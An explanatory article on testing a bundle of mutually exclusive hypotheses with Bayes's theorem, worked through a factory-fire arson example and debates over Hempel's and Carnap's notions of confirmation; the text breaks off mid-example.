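# Testing a Bundle of Incompatible Hypotheses against Evidence

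## Hypotheses, evidence and Bayes's theorem

A hypothesis is a claim about what happened or how things stand, and evidence is anything an investigator learns that makes a hypothesis more or less probable. People often defend several hypotheses as if they were one. Someone who believes a fire was arson may suspect an owner who wanted the insurance money, a competitor, or a worker with a grudge. These hypotheses are incompatible if each says that its suspect acted alone. A bundle is a set of incompatible hypotheses that people speak of as one position. Each hypothesis in the bundle is a member, and a competing hypothesis outside it is a rival. Investigators usually weigh evidence among these hypotheses using Bayes's theorem, a rule of probability.

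### The factory fire

A factory burns down. The investigators give an electrical accident a probability of 70%. They also know of three people with a motive for arson: the owner, a competitor, and a dismissed worker. They give each of them 10%, assuming that any arsonist acted alone. The bundle "arson" therefore starts at 30%, and its rival is the accident hypothesis.

These four hypotheses are mutually exclusive, so no two of them can both be true. Without the words "acted alone", "the owner did it" and "the worker did it" could both be true if the owner hired the worker, and adding their probabilities would count the conspiracy twice. An investigator who takes a conspiracy seriously should add it as a fifth hypothesis.

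"Arson" is a disjunction, a statement of the form "H1 or H2 or H3", which is true if at least one of its parts is true. When the parts are mutually exclusive, the probability of the disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. This is an axiom of probability, from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives the rule for any number of hypotheses. The 30% probability of arson is therefore the sum of 10% for each of the three hypotheses.

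The four are also exhaustive, so one of them must be true. Real investigators can rarely assume this. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) strictly requires the list to contain every proposition to which the reasoner assigns a probability above zero. One way to meet this requirement is to add a hypothesis that covers all remaining possibilities. In a murder case analysed in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025), the hypotheses were that the killer was the defendant, a Samoan, or someone who was neither. For the fire, suppose that the investigators have ruled out lightning, a dropped cigarette and every other alternative to the four.

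The starting figures are priors. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the reasoner takes a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of a probability textbook, warns that "prior" need not mean earlier in time. If the investigators heard about the insurance before they learned how often bad wiring causes factory fires, the fire statistics could still go into the prior, with the insurance as the evidence.

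### Likelihoods

Now the first clue comes in. Shortly before the fire, the owner had raised the insurance cover on the building.

To use the clue, the investigators need its likelihood on each hypothesis, which is the probability of finding this evidence if that hypothesis is true. They put it at 0.5 if the owner burned the factory, because an owner planning a fire has an obvious reason to raise the cover, though a careful one might leave it alone to avoid suspicion. They put it at 0.05 on each of the other three hypotheses, because businesses occasionally raise their cover for ordinary reasons, and neither a faulty cable nor a resentful worker affects the policy. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes how to estimate such numbers by imagining a world in which the hypothesis is true, even if you find it far-fetched, and asking what you would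 expect to see.

"If the owner did it, there was a 50% chance of a raised policy" does not mean "given the raised policy, there is a 50% chance that the owner did it", though the two are easy to confuse. Jaynes writes that a likelihood is "not itself a probability" for the hypothesis. One sign of this is that likelihoods need not add up to one. In *Bayes' rule, odds form*, three suspects in a murder would have used a wrench with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 30%, which add up to 180%. The sum has no meaning because only the proportion 2 : 3 : 1 matters, and multiplying all three numbers by the same constant would change nothing.

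This is why an investigator can learn nothing from a likelihood without comparing it with another. If the raised cover had been 0.5 probable on all four hypotheses, it would have fitted the owner's guilt just as well as before but been useless as evidence. If the figures had been 0.005 for the owner and 0.0005 for everybody else, the clue would have been very improbable on every hypothesis, but its effect would have been exactly the same as with 0.5 and 0.05. Small likelihoods are normal, because a detailed enough description of any burnt building is wildly improbable on every hypothesis, including the true one.

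In *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Abram Demski compares judging a hypothesis by itself to judging a plan by itself. You can work out a plan's chance of success, but you cannot tell whether to adopt it without knowing the best alternatives.

Jaynes gives an example of what happens when the best hypothesis is missing. A warehouse holds boxes of widgets from eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six and the eleventh makes one in three, so a box picked at random has a prior probability of 1/11 of being from the bad machine. An inspector tests fifty widgets from the box and all of them are defective. If the only hypotheses are that the box came from a one-in-six machine or from the one-in-three machine, the probability that it came from the one-in-three machine is within about one part in a hundred trillion of 1. This conclusion is not credible,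 because a machine with a one-in-three defect rate would almost never produce fifty defective widgets in a row. The hypothesis gets a high probability only because the result is even less likely under the other one. Jaynes then adds a third hypothesis, that something went badly wrong and the box is 99% defective, with a prior of one in a million. Eleven defective widgets in a row are now enough to make this the most probable explanation.

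### The theorem for several hypotheses

Bayes's theorem combines priors and likelihoods. For a list of hypotheses H1 to Hn that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and evidence E, it runs:

P(Hi given E) = P(Hi) × P(E given Hi) ÷ [P(H1) × P(E given H1) + … + P(Hn) × P(E given Hn)]

In words: multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all the products. The division makes the posteriors add up to 100% again. Applied to the raised insurance cover:

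| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10% | 0.5 | 0.050 | 52.6% |
| Competitor | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5.3% |
| Dismissed worker | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5.3% |
| Electrical accident | 70% | 0.05 | 0.035 | 36.8% |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.095 | 100% |

The clue raises the probability of arson (the first three rows together) from 30% to 63.2%, and so confirms it in the sense of making it more probable. Evidence can do this without making a hypothesis probable, but here the clue does both.

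The owner's posterior of 52.6% is close to the likelihood of 0.5 only by coincidence. If the investigators had given the owner a prior of 1% and moved the other nine percentage points to the accident, the same clue with the same likelihoods would have raised the owner's probability only to 9.2%.

The competitor and the worker lose about half their probability, although nothing about an insurance policy directly suggests that they are innocent. Their probabilities fall because the total must stay at 100% and the owner's has risen. The sum of the products, 0.095, is the average likelihood of the clue over all four hypotheses, weighted by their priors. A hypothesis becomes more probable if its own likelihood is above that average and less probable if it is below. The owner's likelihood of 0.5 is above it, and the other three hypotheses, at 0.05 each, are below it.

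Evidence can also leave a hypothesis's probability almost unchanged, when the hypothesis predicts that evidence about as well as the hypotheses do on average. In Skillful Reasoning's *Bayes Bars with Multiple Hypotheses*, part of an online textbook, a businessman has fallen from a balcony, and a detective considers accident, suicide and murder, judging accident a little less likely than the other two. The detective searches the house for a suicide note and finds none. An accident would almost never come with a note, a suicide would about half the time, and a murderer might occasionally forge one. So the missing note raises the probability of accident, lowers that of suicide, and leaves that of murder roughly unchanged. Asking whether the missing note is "evidence of foul play" would get a muddled answer, because foul play covers only murder, and the probabilities of the other two hypotheses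 move in opposite directions.

The clue also changes the weights within the arson bundle, which are each member's share of the bundle's probability. Before the clue, each of the three members had a third. Afterwards, the owner has 83% and the other two have about 8% each. Reporting only that the probability of arson rose from 30% to 63.2% leaves out that most of it is now on the owner.

### Odds and Bayes factors

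The same calculation is often easier in odds, the ratio of one probability to another. Before the clue, the odds of the owner against the accident were 10 to 70, or 1 to 7. The clue is ten times as probable if the owner did it as it is if the wiring was at fault, so the odds become 10 to 7. This multiplier of ten is the Bayes factor, the likelihood of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its likelihood on another. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor.

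For hypotheses as definite as these, "Bayes factor" and "likelihood ratio" mean the same thing. The terms differ in meaning when a hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers several more specific ones. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) notes that the likelihood ratio then has no immediate definition, whereas a Bayes factor averages over the specific hypotheses using a prior. A bundle is composite, and statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether it has a likelihood of its own.

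A Bayes factor compares only two hypotheses and gives no information about the rest. The raised cover has a likelihood of 0.05 under both the competitor and the accident hypotheses, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 and their odds stay at 1 : 7. Yet both lost nearly half their probability to a third hypothesis. *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence* (Balding, Fenton and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of statisticians, lawyers and forensic scientists, gives the example of a shoemark at a crime scene that might come from Fred's shoe or Jane's. The ratio of the two likelihoods shows which shoe the mark supports better. A ratio above 1 in favour of Fred's shoe also shows that its probability has gone up only if the mark must have come from one of those two shoes.

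A large Bayes factor also doesn't show which hypothesis is more probable. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, tells experts to assess how much more probable their observations would be if one proposition were true rather than the other. It also tells them to make clear that this doesn't settle which proposition is more likely to be true, which depends on all the other evidence as well and is for the court to judge. Confusing the two comparisons is called transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. If the owner's prior is 1%, the Bayes factor against the accident is still ten, but the accident remains much more probable.

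A hypothesis's odds against one rival also differ from its odds against all its rivals together. After the clue, the odds on the owner are 10 to 7 against the accident but 10 to 9 against all the other hypotheses combined. The difference matters most when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the likelihood of the evidence on "none of the above" can almost never be calculated, so posteriors hold only relative to the hypotheses on the list. If the investigators had overlooked a cause of the fire, the ratios among their four hypotheses would still hold, but each percentage would be an upper limit on the true posterior.

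### Several clues at once

When a second clue arrives, the investigators use the posteriors from the first as their new priors and multiply again. *Bayes' rule*, a page on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, gives an example. Half the coins in a bathtub are fair, a third land heads 75% of the time, and a sixth land heads 25% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips tails, heads, tails. The priors are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Each tails multiplies them by 2 : 1 : 3 and the heads by 2 : 3 : 1, which gives 24 : 6 : 9, so the probability that the coin is fair is 24/39, or about 62%.

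Multiplying in this way is valid because the flips are conditionally independent. Two pieces of evidence are independent given a hypothesis if, assuming the hypothesis is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Once you know which kind of coin you hold, the result of the first flip does not change the probability of heads on the second. The owner's increased insurance and a revaluation of the building that same week would not be independent, because people who raise their cover tend to get a valuation, guilty or not. Treating the two clues as independent would count nearly the same fact twice.

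Two facts are independent in this sense if learning one should not change your expectations about the other, which is a separate question from whether one physically influences the other. In Jaynes's example, the apple crop and the peach crop do not affect each other, but learning that it was a good year for apples should change your expectations about peaches.

The second case from Arbital shows how the independence assumption can fail when one hypothesis is a bundle of several. At a workshop, one participant took another to a museum and, on a different day, to see their workplace. Another attendee judged each outing twelve times as likely if the two were romantically involved as if they were strangers, multiplied twelve by twelve, and concluded that they were almost certainly romantically involved. They turned out to be childhood acquaintances. Arbital attributes the error to double counting,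 because after the museum trip the workplace visit was no longer surprising even for a pair with no romance between them. A reader objects that the error was leaving out friendship as an alternative. Both explanations are right, because "not romantically involved" covers both strangers and old friends. The two outings may well be independent given either one, but the museum trip makes old friends far more probable than strangers, and old friends visit each other's workplaces.

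The same is true of "arson". Suppose the raised insurance cover fits the owner, a second clue fits the competitor, and a third fits the worker. Someone who treats arson as a single hypothesis may count all three clues in its favour. It is a mistake to credit a bundle with every clue that fits some member when no single member fits them all. If the fire was arson, one particular person set it, and that person's guilt has to account for all three clues. If it was the owner, the clues that seemed to point to the competitor and the worker are coincidences, just as they are if the wiring was to blame.

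By Bayes's theorem, the first clue raises the probability of arson from 30% to 63.2%. The mistake is to give each later clue the weight it would have had if it had arrived alone. After the first clue, most of the probability of arson lies with the owner, so a clue that fits only the worker is much less probable given arson than it would have been at the start. Jaynes leaves a general version of this as an exercise. If there are more than two exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and the clues are independent given each hypothesis and also given its negation, then at most one clue can change the probability of each hypothesis. "Arson" here is the negation of "accident", so an investigator cannot in general multiply the evidence for arson clue by clue, as if arson were a single hypothesis.

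Demski ran into a mild form of the problem in an invented example about a data breach. After checking the possible kinds of breach against the evidence, Demski found the case for a breach weaker than it had first seemed, partly because the prior was low and partly because no particular kind had much in its favour. To test a general suspicion like this, an investigator has to score each kind of breach, or each suspected arsonist, on every clue, including those that fit it badly, and add up the probabilities only at the end.

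## When evidence for one member confirms the bundle

The raised insurance cover was evidence that the owner set the fire, and also evidence of arson. Evidence can support the owner's guilt without supporting arson, even though a fire that the owner set is by definition arson. The laws of probability determine exactly when this happens.

### The rule for incompatible hypotheses

The members of a bundle exclude one another, so the bundle's probability is the sum of theirs both before and after any clue. The change in the bundle's probability must then be the sum of the changes in its members:

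change in P(arson) = change in P(owner) + change in P(competitor) + change in P(worker)

With the insurance clue, the owner gained 42.6 percentage points and the other two lost 4.7 each, so arson gained 33.2.

An investigator can also predict the direction of the change without working out every posterior. Adding up Bayes's theorem over the members, with P(E) for the average likelihood of the clue over all the hypotheses, gives:

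P(bundle given E) = P(bundle) × (average likelihood within the bundle) ÷ P(E)

The bundle's likelihood is the average of its members' likelihoods, each weighted by that member's share of the bundle's prior. E raises the bundle's probability if this average is higher than P(E). P(E) is a weighted average of the likelihoods inside and outside the bundle, so it lies between the two. E therefore confirms the bundle exactly when the average likelihood is higher inside the bundle than outside it.

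Evidence confirms a bundle if and only if the evidence's average likelihood, weighted by the priors, is higher on the hypotheses in the bundle than on those outside it. This holds whether or not the average inside the bundle counts as the bundle's own likelihood. The insurance clue has an average likelihood of (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.2 on the three arson hypotheses and a likelihood of 0.05 on the accident, so it confirms the arson bundle.

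### A member rises and the bundle falls

Suppose the investigators have not heard about the insurance, and their first clue is security footage showing that no outsider entered the site in the hours before the fire. They put the likelihood of this footage at 0.9 if the owner set the fire, since an owner has keys and would choose a quiet evening. They put it at 0.03 if a competitor or a dismissed worker did, since either would have had to get past the cameras unseen. If the wiring was at fault, they put it at 0.6, since the site only needed to have no deliveries or visitors that evening.

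| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10% | 0.9 | 17.4% | +7.4 |
| Competitor | 10% | 0.03 | 0.6% | −9.4 |
| Dismissed worker | 10% | 0.03 | 0.6% | −9.4 |
| Arson (the three above) | 30% | 0.32 on average | 18.6% | −11.4 |
| Electrical accident | 70% | 0.6 | 81.4% | +11.4 |

The footage fits the owner's guilt better than it fits an accident, and it nearly doubles the probability that the owner set the fire. The probability of arson still falls by more than a third, because the footage nearly rules out the other two suspects.

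Footage like this could not have confirmed arson, however well it fitted the hypothesis that the owner did it. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, and the owner hypothesis has only a third of the bundle's weight, so even a perfect fit would bring the bundle's average likelihood to about 0.35, well below the 0.6 outside the bundle. In general, a clue that is nearly impossible on every member but one can confirm the bundle only if its likelihood outside the bundle is lower than roughly that member's weight within it.

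Whether the footage is evidence for arson depends on how probable each suspect already is. These weights change as evidence comes in, so the same footage can count against arson at one stage of an inquiry and for it at another. After the insurance clue, the owner holds 83% of the bundle. The average likelihood of the footage on arson is then about 0.76, which is above 0.6, so the footage raises arson from 63.2% to 68.3%, provided that the two clues are independent given each hypothesis. The footage switches from counting against arson to counting for it when the owner holds just under two thirds of the bundle. The order of the clues does not change the final figure. If the investigators see the footage first, arson falls to 18.6%, and the insurance clue then raises it to the same 68.3%.

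The answer also depends on how people group the hypotheses. A detective and an insurer can both read the footage correctly and reach different conclusions. On the footage alone, the detective has less reason than before to open an arson inquiry. The insurer, who must pay for an accident or a stranger's crime but not for a fire that the policyholder set, has more reason to be suspicious.

A die gives the same pattern without any estimated numbers. Before the throw, "six" has a probability of 1/6 and "six or an odd number" has a probability of 4/6. Then someone who has seen the die reports that the number is even. The probability of "six" rises to 1/3, and the probability of "six or an odd number" falls to 1/3 because six is its only even member.

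### Refuting a member

If the investigators return to their starting priors and the police establish that the owner was in hospital under anaesthetic on the night of the fire, the owner's probability falls from 10% to zero. This evidence is equally probable on each of the other three hypotheses, so the investigators divide those probabilities by 0.9 to make them add up to 100%. The competitor and the worker each rise from 10% to 11.1%, and the accident rises from 70% to 77.8%. Arson as a whole falls from 30% to 22.2%.

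The bundle's new probability is (b − p) ÷ (1 − p), where b is the bundle's probability before the evidence and p is that of the member the evidence refutes. This is lower than b unless the bundle was already certain. The drop follows from the rule about averages, because "The owner is innocent" has a likelihood of 0 on one member and 1 on everything else, so its average likelihood is below 1 inside the bundle and exactly 1 outside it.

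If the owner is innocent, the accident takes 7.8 of the owner's ten percentage points, because it held seven ninths of the remaining probability. It is easy to assume instead that the competitor or the worker must have done it, which passes the whole 10% to them and leaves arson at 30%. That transfer would be right only if the investigators already knew that somebody had set the fire. In experiments, people often fail to lower the bundle's probability.

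Clearing the competitor as well would lower the probability of arson to 12.5%, and clearing the worker would lower it to zero. A bundle with many improbable members loses less probability each time one is ruled out. If the same 30% were spread over thirty suspects at 1% each, clearing one would lower arson only to 29.3%, a loss that defenders of the arson hypothesis could easily overlook. Clearing ten would lower it to 22.2%, the same as clearing the owner did.

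Evidence that rules out one member can still confirm the bundle if it also favours the remaining members over the alternatives to the bundle. Suppose a witness saw someone, certainly not the owner, carrying petrol cans into the factory. That report might have a likelihood of 0.1 if the competitor or the worker set the fire, and 0.001 if the wiring was at fault. It rules out the owner and raises the probability of arson to about 97%.

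### Hempel's condition and Carnap's objection

The assumption that evidence for the owner's guilt must also be evidence for arson was once treated as a principle. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, the philosopher Carl Hempel (1945) set out conditions that any definition of confirmation should meet. Under one of these, the special consequence condition, an observation that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows logically from it. "The owner did it" entails "it was arson", so the footage would have to confirm arson. Hempel's reason was that a consequence only repeats all or part of the hypothesis's content.

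William Barrett had already objected in 1941 that an observation might confirm A, and with it "A and B", without bearing on B, even though "A and B" entails B. Hempel replied that Barrett was using a converse rule, that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. If this rule held along with the special consequence condition, that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms what it entails, anything would confirm anything. Observing that an object is a raven would confirm "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds", and would therefore confirm Hooke's law, which describes how springs stretch. Hempel kept the special consequence condition and gave up the converse.

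If "confirm" means "raise the probability of", Hempel's own condition that evidence for a statement also confirms its consequences fails too. The Error Statistics blog post *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) combines general relativity's prediction that the sun bends starlight by a certain angle with the claim that the radioactivity of water dumped in the ocean at Fukushima is within acceptable levels. The water has no effect on starlight, so observing the predicted angle is as probable on the two claims together as on the relativity claim alone. The observation therefore raises the probability of the combined statement, but not the probability that the water is safe, which the combined statement entails. Barrett's example was sound on this reading of "confirm", though the post still describes Hempel's condition as plausible.

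Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) explains why Hempel's condition seems natural by separating two meanings of "confirm". In the absolute sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it leaves the hypothesis with a probability above some high threshold. In the relevance, or incremental, sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Hempel's condition is false in the relevance sense but true in the absolute sense. If the owner's guilt is 80% probable, arson is at least 80% probable, because if the owner did it, somebody did.

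Hempel's reply to Barrett moves from one sense of confirmation to the other. Hempel defended the condition as the yes-or-no counterpart of the principle that a consequence cannot have a lower degree of confirmation than the statement it follows from. That principle concerns how probable two statements are at one time, not whether either has become more or less probable. After the footage, arson at 18.6% is still more probable than the owner's guilt at 17.4%, as it must be, although the probability of arson has fallen and that of the owner's guilt has risen.

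Hempel also proposed a consistency condition, under which no consistent observation confirms two hypotheses that contradict each other. In the absolute sense, this holds for any threshold of one half or more, since two incompatible hypotheses can't both be more probable than not. In the relevance sense it fails, because evidence can confirm several members of a bundle at once. Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the example of a card drawn from an ordinary deck. Learning that the card is red raises the probability that it is a heart from 1/4 to 1/2, and does the same for a diamond. Hempel saw the difficulty, noting that a finite set of measurements can fit several incompatible curves, but kept the condition.

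Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, considers Carnap's diagnosis uncharitable. On Huber's reading, Hempel wanted hypotheses to be both plausible and informative, and saw that these aims conflict. A logically weaker statement can be true in more ways but tells you less. "Arson" is more plausible than "the owner did it" but less useful to a detective. Hempel's conditions make sense together as conditions on plausibility alone, and in Huber's account Hempel dropped the converse rule because it concerns informativeness. This reading makes Hempel's position more coherent, but the special consequence condition still fails if "confirm" means "raise the probability of".

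The condition holds in many ordinary cases. Hájek and Joyce state in *Confirmation* that it fails only when the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis but lowers that of the rest of the consequence by more. In the fire, the rest of arson is the possibility that the competitor or the worker did it. Its probability fell by 18.8 points, while the owner's rose by 7.4. If the footage had been irrelevant to the other two suspects, or had counted in their favour, it would have confirmed arson as well.

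### A chess tournament and a case of pneumonia

Hempel accepted Carnap's general approach in a 1964 postscript. In *Confirmation and Relevance*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon thought that Hempel had accepted it too calmly and that few people had noticed how strange its consequences were. Salmon collected examples, most of them from Carnap, including one in which evidence confirms each of two hypotheses but disconfirms the statement that at least one of them is true.

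Ten people are playing in a chess tournament, and each has the same chance of winning.

| | Local players | Players from out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Five of the ten players are from out of town and five are seniors, so the hypotheses "someone from out of town wins" and "a senior wins" each have a probability of 1/2. Seven players are at least one of the two, so the disjunction has a probability of 7/10. We then learn that a woman has won. Of the five women, three are both from out of town and seniors, and the other two are neither. The probability of each hypothesis rises to 3/5, while the probability of the disjunction falls to 3/5.

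The result depends on the overlap between the hypotheses. Adding the two probabilities would count that overlap twice, so the rule for a disjunction subtracts it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The change in the probability of "A or B" equals the change in the probability of A, plus the change in the probability of B, minus the change in the probability of "A and B". In the tournament, the probability of each hypothesis rises by 1/10, but the probability that a senior from out of town wins rises from 3/10 to 6/10, so the probability of the disjunction changes by 1/10 + 1/10 − 3/10 = −1/10. Evidence that confirms both hypotheses can lower the probability of their disjunction only if it raises the probability that both are true by more than the two gains combined.

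If A and B are incompatible, "A and B" has a probability of zero both before and after the evidence, so the change in the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the changes for A and for B. A clue therefore confirms a bundle of incompatible hypotheses if it confirms at least one member and lowers the probability of none. A clue can confirm one member and still lower the probability of the bundle, as the footage did, but only if it lowers the probability of another member.

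Salmon's medical example shows how a person might mistake overlapping hypotheses for a bundle. A superficial diagnosis makes it 98% certain that Jones has pneumonia. Bacterial and viral pneumonia each have a probability of 50%, and there is a 2% chance that he has both. Then a special test for the double infection comes back positive. The test rarely does so for people with only one kind, so most of its false positives come from people with neither. The probabilities of bacterial and viral pneumonia each rise to 90%, and the probability of both rises to 89%. By the formula above, the probability that Jones has pneumonia at all falls to 90 + 90 − 89 = 91%, so the test disconfirms pneumonia even though it confirms each kind.

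The puzzle goes away once the hypotheses exclude one another. "Bacterial only" and "viral only" each fall from 48% to 1%, while "both" rises from 2% to 89%. Together, the first two fall by slightly more than "both" rises, as in the fire example. Anyone adding probabilities in a case like this should first make the overlap a separate member, as with the conspiracy between the owner and the worker.

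Salmon called such possibilities "shocking and counterintuitive" but had no actual example from the history of science. Salmon concluded that the bare statement "this evidence confirms that hypothesis" carries very little information. To know how the evidence affects a disjunction, one needs at least rough numbers for each hypothesis and for how they are related.

When a disjunction becomes less probable, it becomes more probable that neither hypothesis is true. Koscholke has since called this NOR-confirmation. Evidence that confirms each of two hypotheses and also NOR-confirms them must confirm that both are true. This follows from the subtraction rule, since the disjunction can become less probable while each hypothesis becomes more probable only if their conjunction also becomes more probable. Jones's test results therefore confirm at once that Jones has viral pneumonia, that Jones has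 bacterial pneumonia, that Jones has neither, and that Jones has both. Koscholke's example, an urn of ten balls that differ in colour, size and cleanness, has the same numbers as the chess tournament.

To find out how rare this is, Koscholke generated 10 million random probability functions over three variables, one for the evidence and two for the hypotheses. Evidence confirmed both hypotheses and also their joint falsity in about 2.5% of all cases, and in about 10% of those where it confirmed both. Simpson's paradox, in which evidence confirms a hypothesis within each of two subgroups but not overall, occurred in about 0.83% of all cases. Because the functions were random, these percentages don't measure how often such cases occur in practice. Koscholke also proves that evidence can't confirm both hypotheses and their joint falsity if the hypotheses are independent of each other both before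 and after the evidence. It also can't do so for members of a bundle, because incompatible hypotheses can't gain any probability of being true together.

### Raising a probability and making it high

Even Carnap confused the two senses of "confirm", as Karl Popper showed with the example of a die. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers that of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3, yet "not six" is still twice as probable as "six". Popper presented this as a contradiction in Carnap's theory. Salmon points out that it would be a contradiction only if "confirm" had its absolute sense throughout, because then "six" would have a high probability and "not six" would not, even though "not six" is the more probable of the two. There is no contradiction if the evidence raises the probability of "six" and lowers that of "not six" but leaves "not six" more probable.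 Carnap acknowledged in 1962 that the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* had mixed the two senses, and he began to write of "firmness" and "increase in firmness" instead.

A bundle can be probable even when none of its members is. On a fair die, "not six" is a bundle of five outcomes. It has a probability of 5/6, while each outcome has a probability of only 1/6. Suppose the fire investigators had started with 20% for each of the three suspects and 40% for the accident. The accident would then be the most probable single explanation, but arson would still be more probable than not, at 60%. The questions "What is the best explanation?" and "Was it arson?" would therefore have correct answers that seem to conflict.

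Courts face this problem. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) discuss a case that Mostyn tried as a judge in January 2014, about whether a mother had turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen supply. The parties agreed on a closed list of possible scenarios, and the judge assigned them probabilities that summed to one. If three explanations in such a case had probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first would be the most probable but still more likely false than true. If a court has to find a fact more probable than not, it has to compare that explanation with the other two combined.

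Jaynes makes the point with larger numbers. He imagines a hypothesis that is 100 times as probable as each of 1,000 alternatives. It looks overwhelmingly favoured in any single comparison, but the alternatives together are 10 times as probable as it is, so its probability is 1/11, or about 9%. The bundle of alternatives has a probability of about 91%, though each alternative has less than 0.1%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when evidence shows that all the credible alternatives to a hypothesis are highly unlikely by comparison, the hypothesis must very probably be true. With 1,000 alternatives, this holds only if their combined probability is low by comparison. For Jaynes's hypothesis to reach a probability of 90%, it would have to be 9,000 times as probable as each alternative.

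## Scoring all the evidence for each hypothesis

To judge a bundle on several clues, an investigator has to multiply each member's likelihoods across the clues before averaging over the members, because the order affects the result.

### The procedure

1. For each hypothesis, inside the bundle and outside it, write down the likelihood of every clue, including the clues that fit it badly.
2. Multiply the likelihoods for each hypothesis. If the clues are conditionally independent given that hypothesis, the product is the likelihood of all the evidence together.
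3. Average the members' products, using their prior weights within the bundle. If there are several rivals, average their products in the same way.
4. Divide the average inside the bundle by the average outside it. The result is the number by which to multiply the bundle's prior odds.

For a bundle with members H1, H2 and so on, prior weights w1, w2 and so on, a single rival R, and clues E1 to Em, this gives:

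Bayes factor = [w1 × P(E1 given H1) × … × P(Em given H1) + w2 × P(E1 given H2) × … × P(Em given H2) + …] ÷ [P(E1 given R) × … × P(Em given R)]

The formula is Bayes's theorem with all the clues treated as one piece of evidence. An investigator who also wants each member's posterior can skip the averaging and apply the theorem to each hypothesis, using its product as the likelihood. Adding up the members' posteriors then gives the same probability for the bundle.

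### Three clues and three suspects

The fire investigators return to their original priors of 10% for each suspect and 70% for an accident. They already know about the raised insurance cover, and now they get two more clues. A witness saw a competitor's van near the factory on the night of the fire, and someone used the dismissed worker's key card that evening, according to the gate log. The investigators give each clue a likelihood of 0.5 if the suspect it implicates set the fire, and 0.05 on every other hypothesis. The 0.05 allows for innocent explanations, since the competitor's vans sometimes pass through the district and the worker may have lent the card to a former colleague.

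| Hypothesis | Prior | Insurance | Van | Key card | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 27.0% |
| Competitor | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 27.0% |
| Dismissed worker | 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00125 | 27.0% |
| Electrical accident | 70% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 18.9% |

Each suspect's product is ten times the accident's, so the average over the three suspects is too. The Bayes factor for arson is therefore 10, which raises the probability of arson from 30% to 81%.

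Crediting arson with every clue that fits some suspect greatly overstates the evidence for it. Each clue then has probability 0.5 under arson and 0.05 under an accident, so the three clues together favour arson by a factor of 1,000, and its probability comes out at 99.8%. This calculation assumes a culprit who was the owner when the policy changed, the competitor when the van drove by, and the worker when the card opened the gate, and no member of the bundle fits that description. Some statisticians do score a composite hypothesis by its best member, but they use the same member for all the evidence, which here would give a factor of 10.

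Averaging the likelihoods over the suspects for each clue and then multiplying the averages would be right only if a new arsonist were picked at random before each clue. The average for each clue is 0.2, four times the clue's likelihood if the fire was an accident. Each factor of 4 is correct for its clue alone, but multiplying the three gives 64, which wrongly puts arson at 96.5%.

| Method | Factor for arson | Probability of arson |
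|---|---|---|
| Best suspect for each clue | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Average for each clue, with fixed weights | 64 | 96.5% |
| Each suspect scored on all the clues | 10 | 81.1% |

An investigator can still take the clues one at a time, but has to update the weights within the bundle after each one:

| Clue | Weights before it (owner, competitor, worker) | Average likelihood on arson | Factor | Probability of arson after it |
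|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.2 | 4 | 63.2% |
| Van | 83%, 8%, 8% | 0.0875 | 1.75 | 75.0% |
| Key card | 48%, 48%, 5% | 0.071 | 1.43 | 81.1% |

The van supports arson much less strongly than the insurance did, because by then the owner is the main suspect, and if the owner is guilty, the van is only a coincidence. The three factors multiply to 10. If the investigators had heard about the van first, the van would have had the factor of 4 and the insurance the factor of 1.75. So how strongly the van supports arson depends on when they hear about it, but it always favors the competitor's guilt over an accident by ten to one.

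The factor is only 10 because if any one suspect set the fire, two of the three clues are coincidences, and if the wiring was at fault, all three are. Adding more suspects and clues of the same kind would not increase it. With ten suspects and ten clues, each pointing to a different suspect, the factor would still be 10, but someone who picked the best suspect for each clue would get ten billion.

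### Clues that count for arson singly and against it together

In that example, every suspect explains the other suspects' clues as well as the accident does. Suppose instead that each suspect explains them worse, because an arsonist would probably wait for a night when nobody else was around, while faulty wiring can start a fire on any night. The investigators therefore lower the likelihood of the van and the key card from 0.05 to 0.01 for the suspects these clues don't point to, and keep it at 0.05 for the accident. They do the same with the insurance clue to keep the sums simple.

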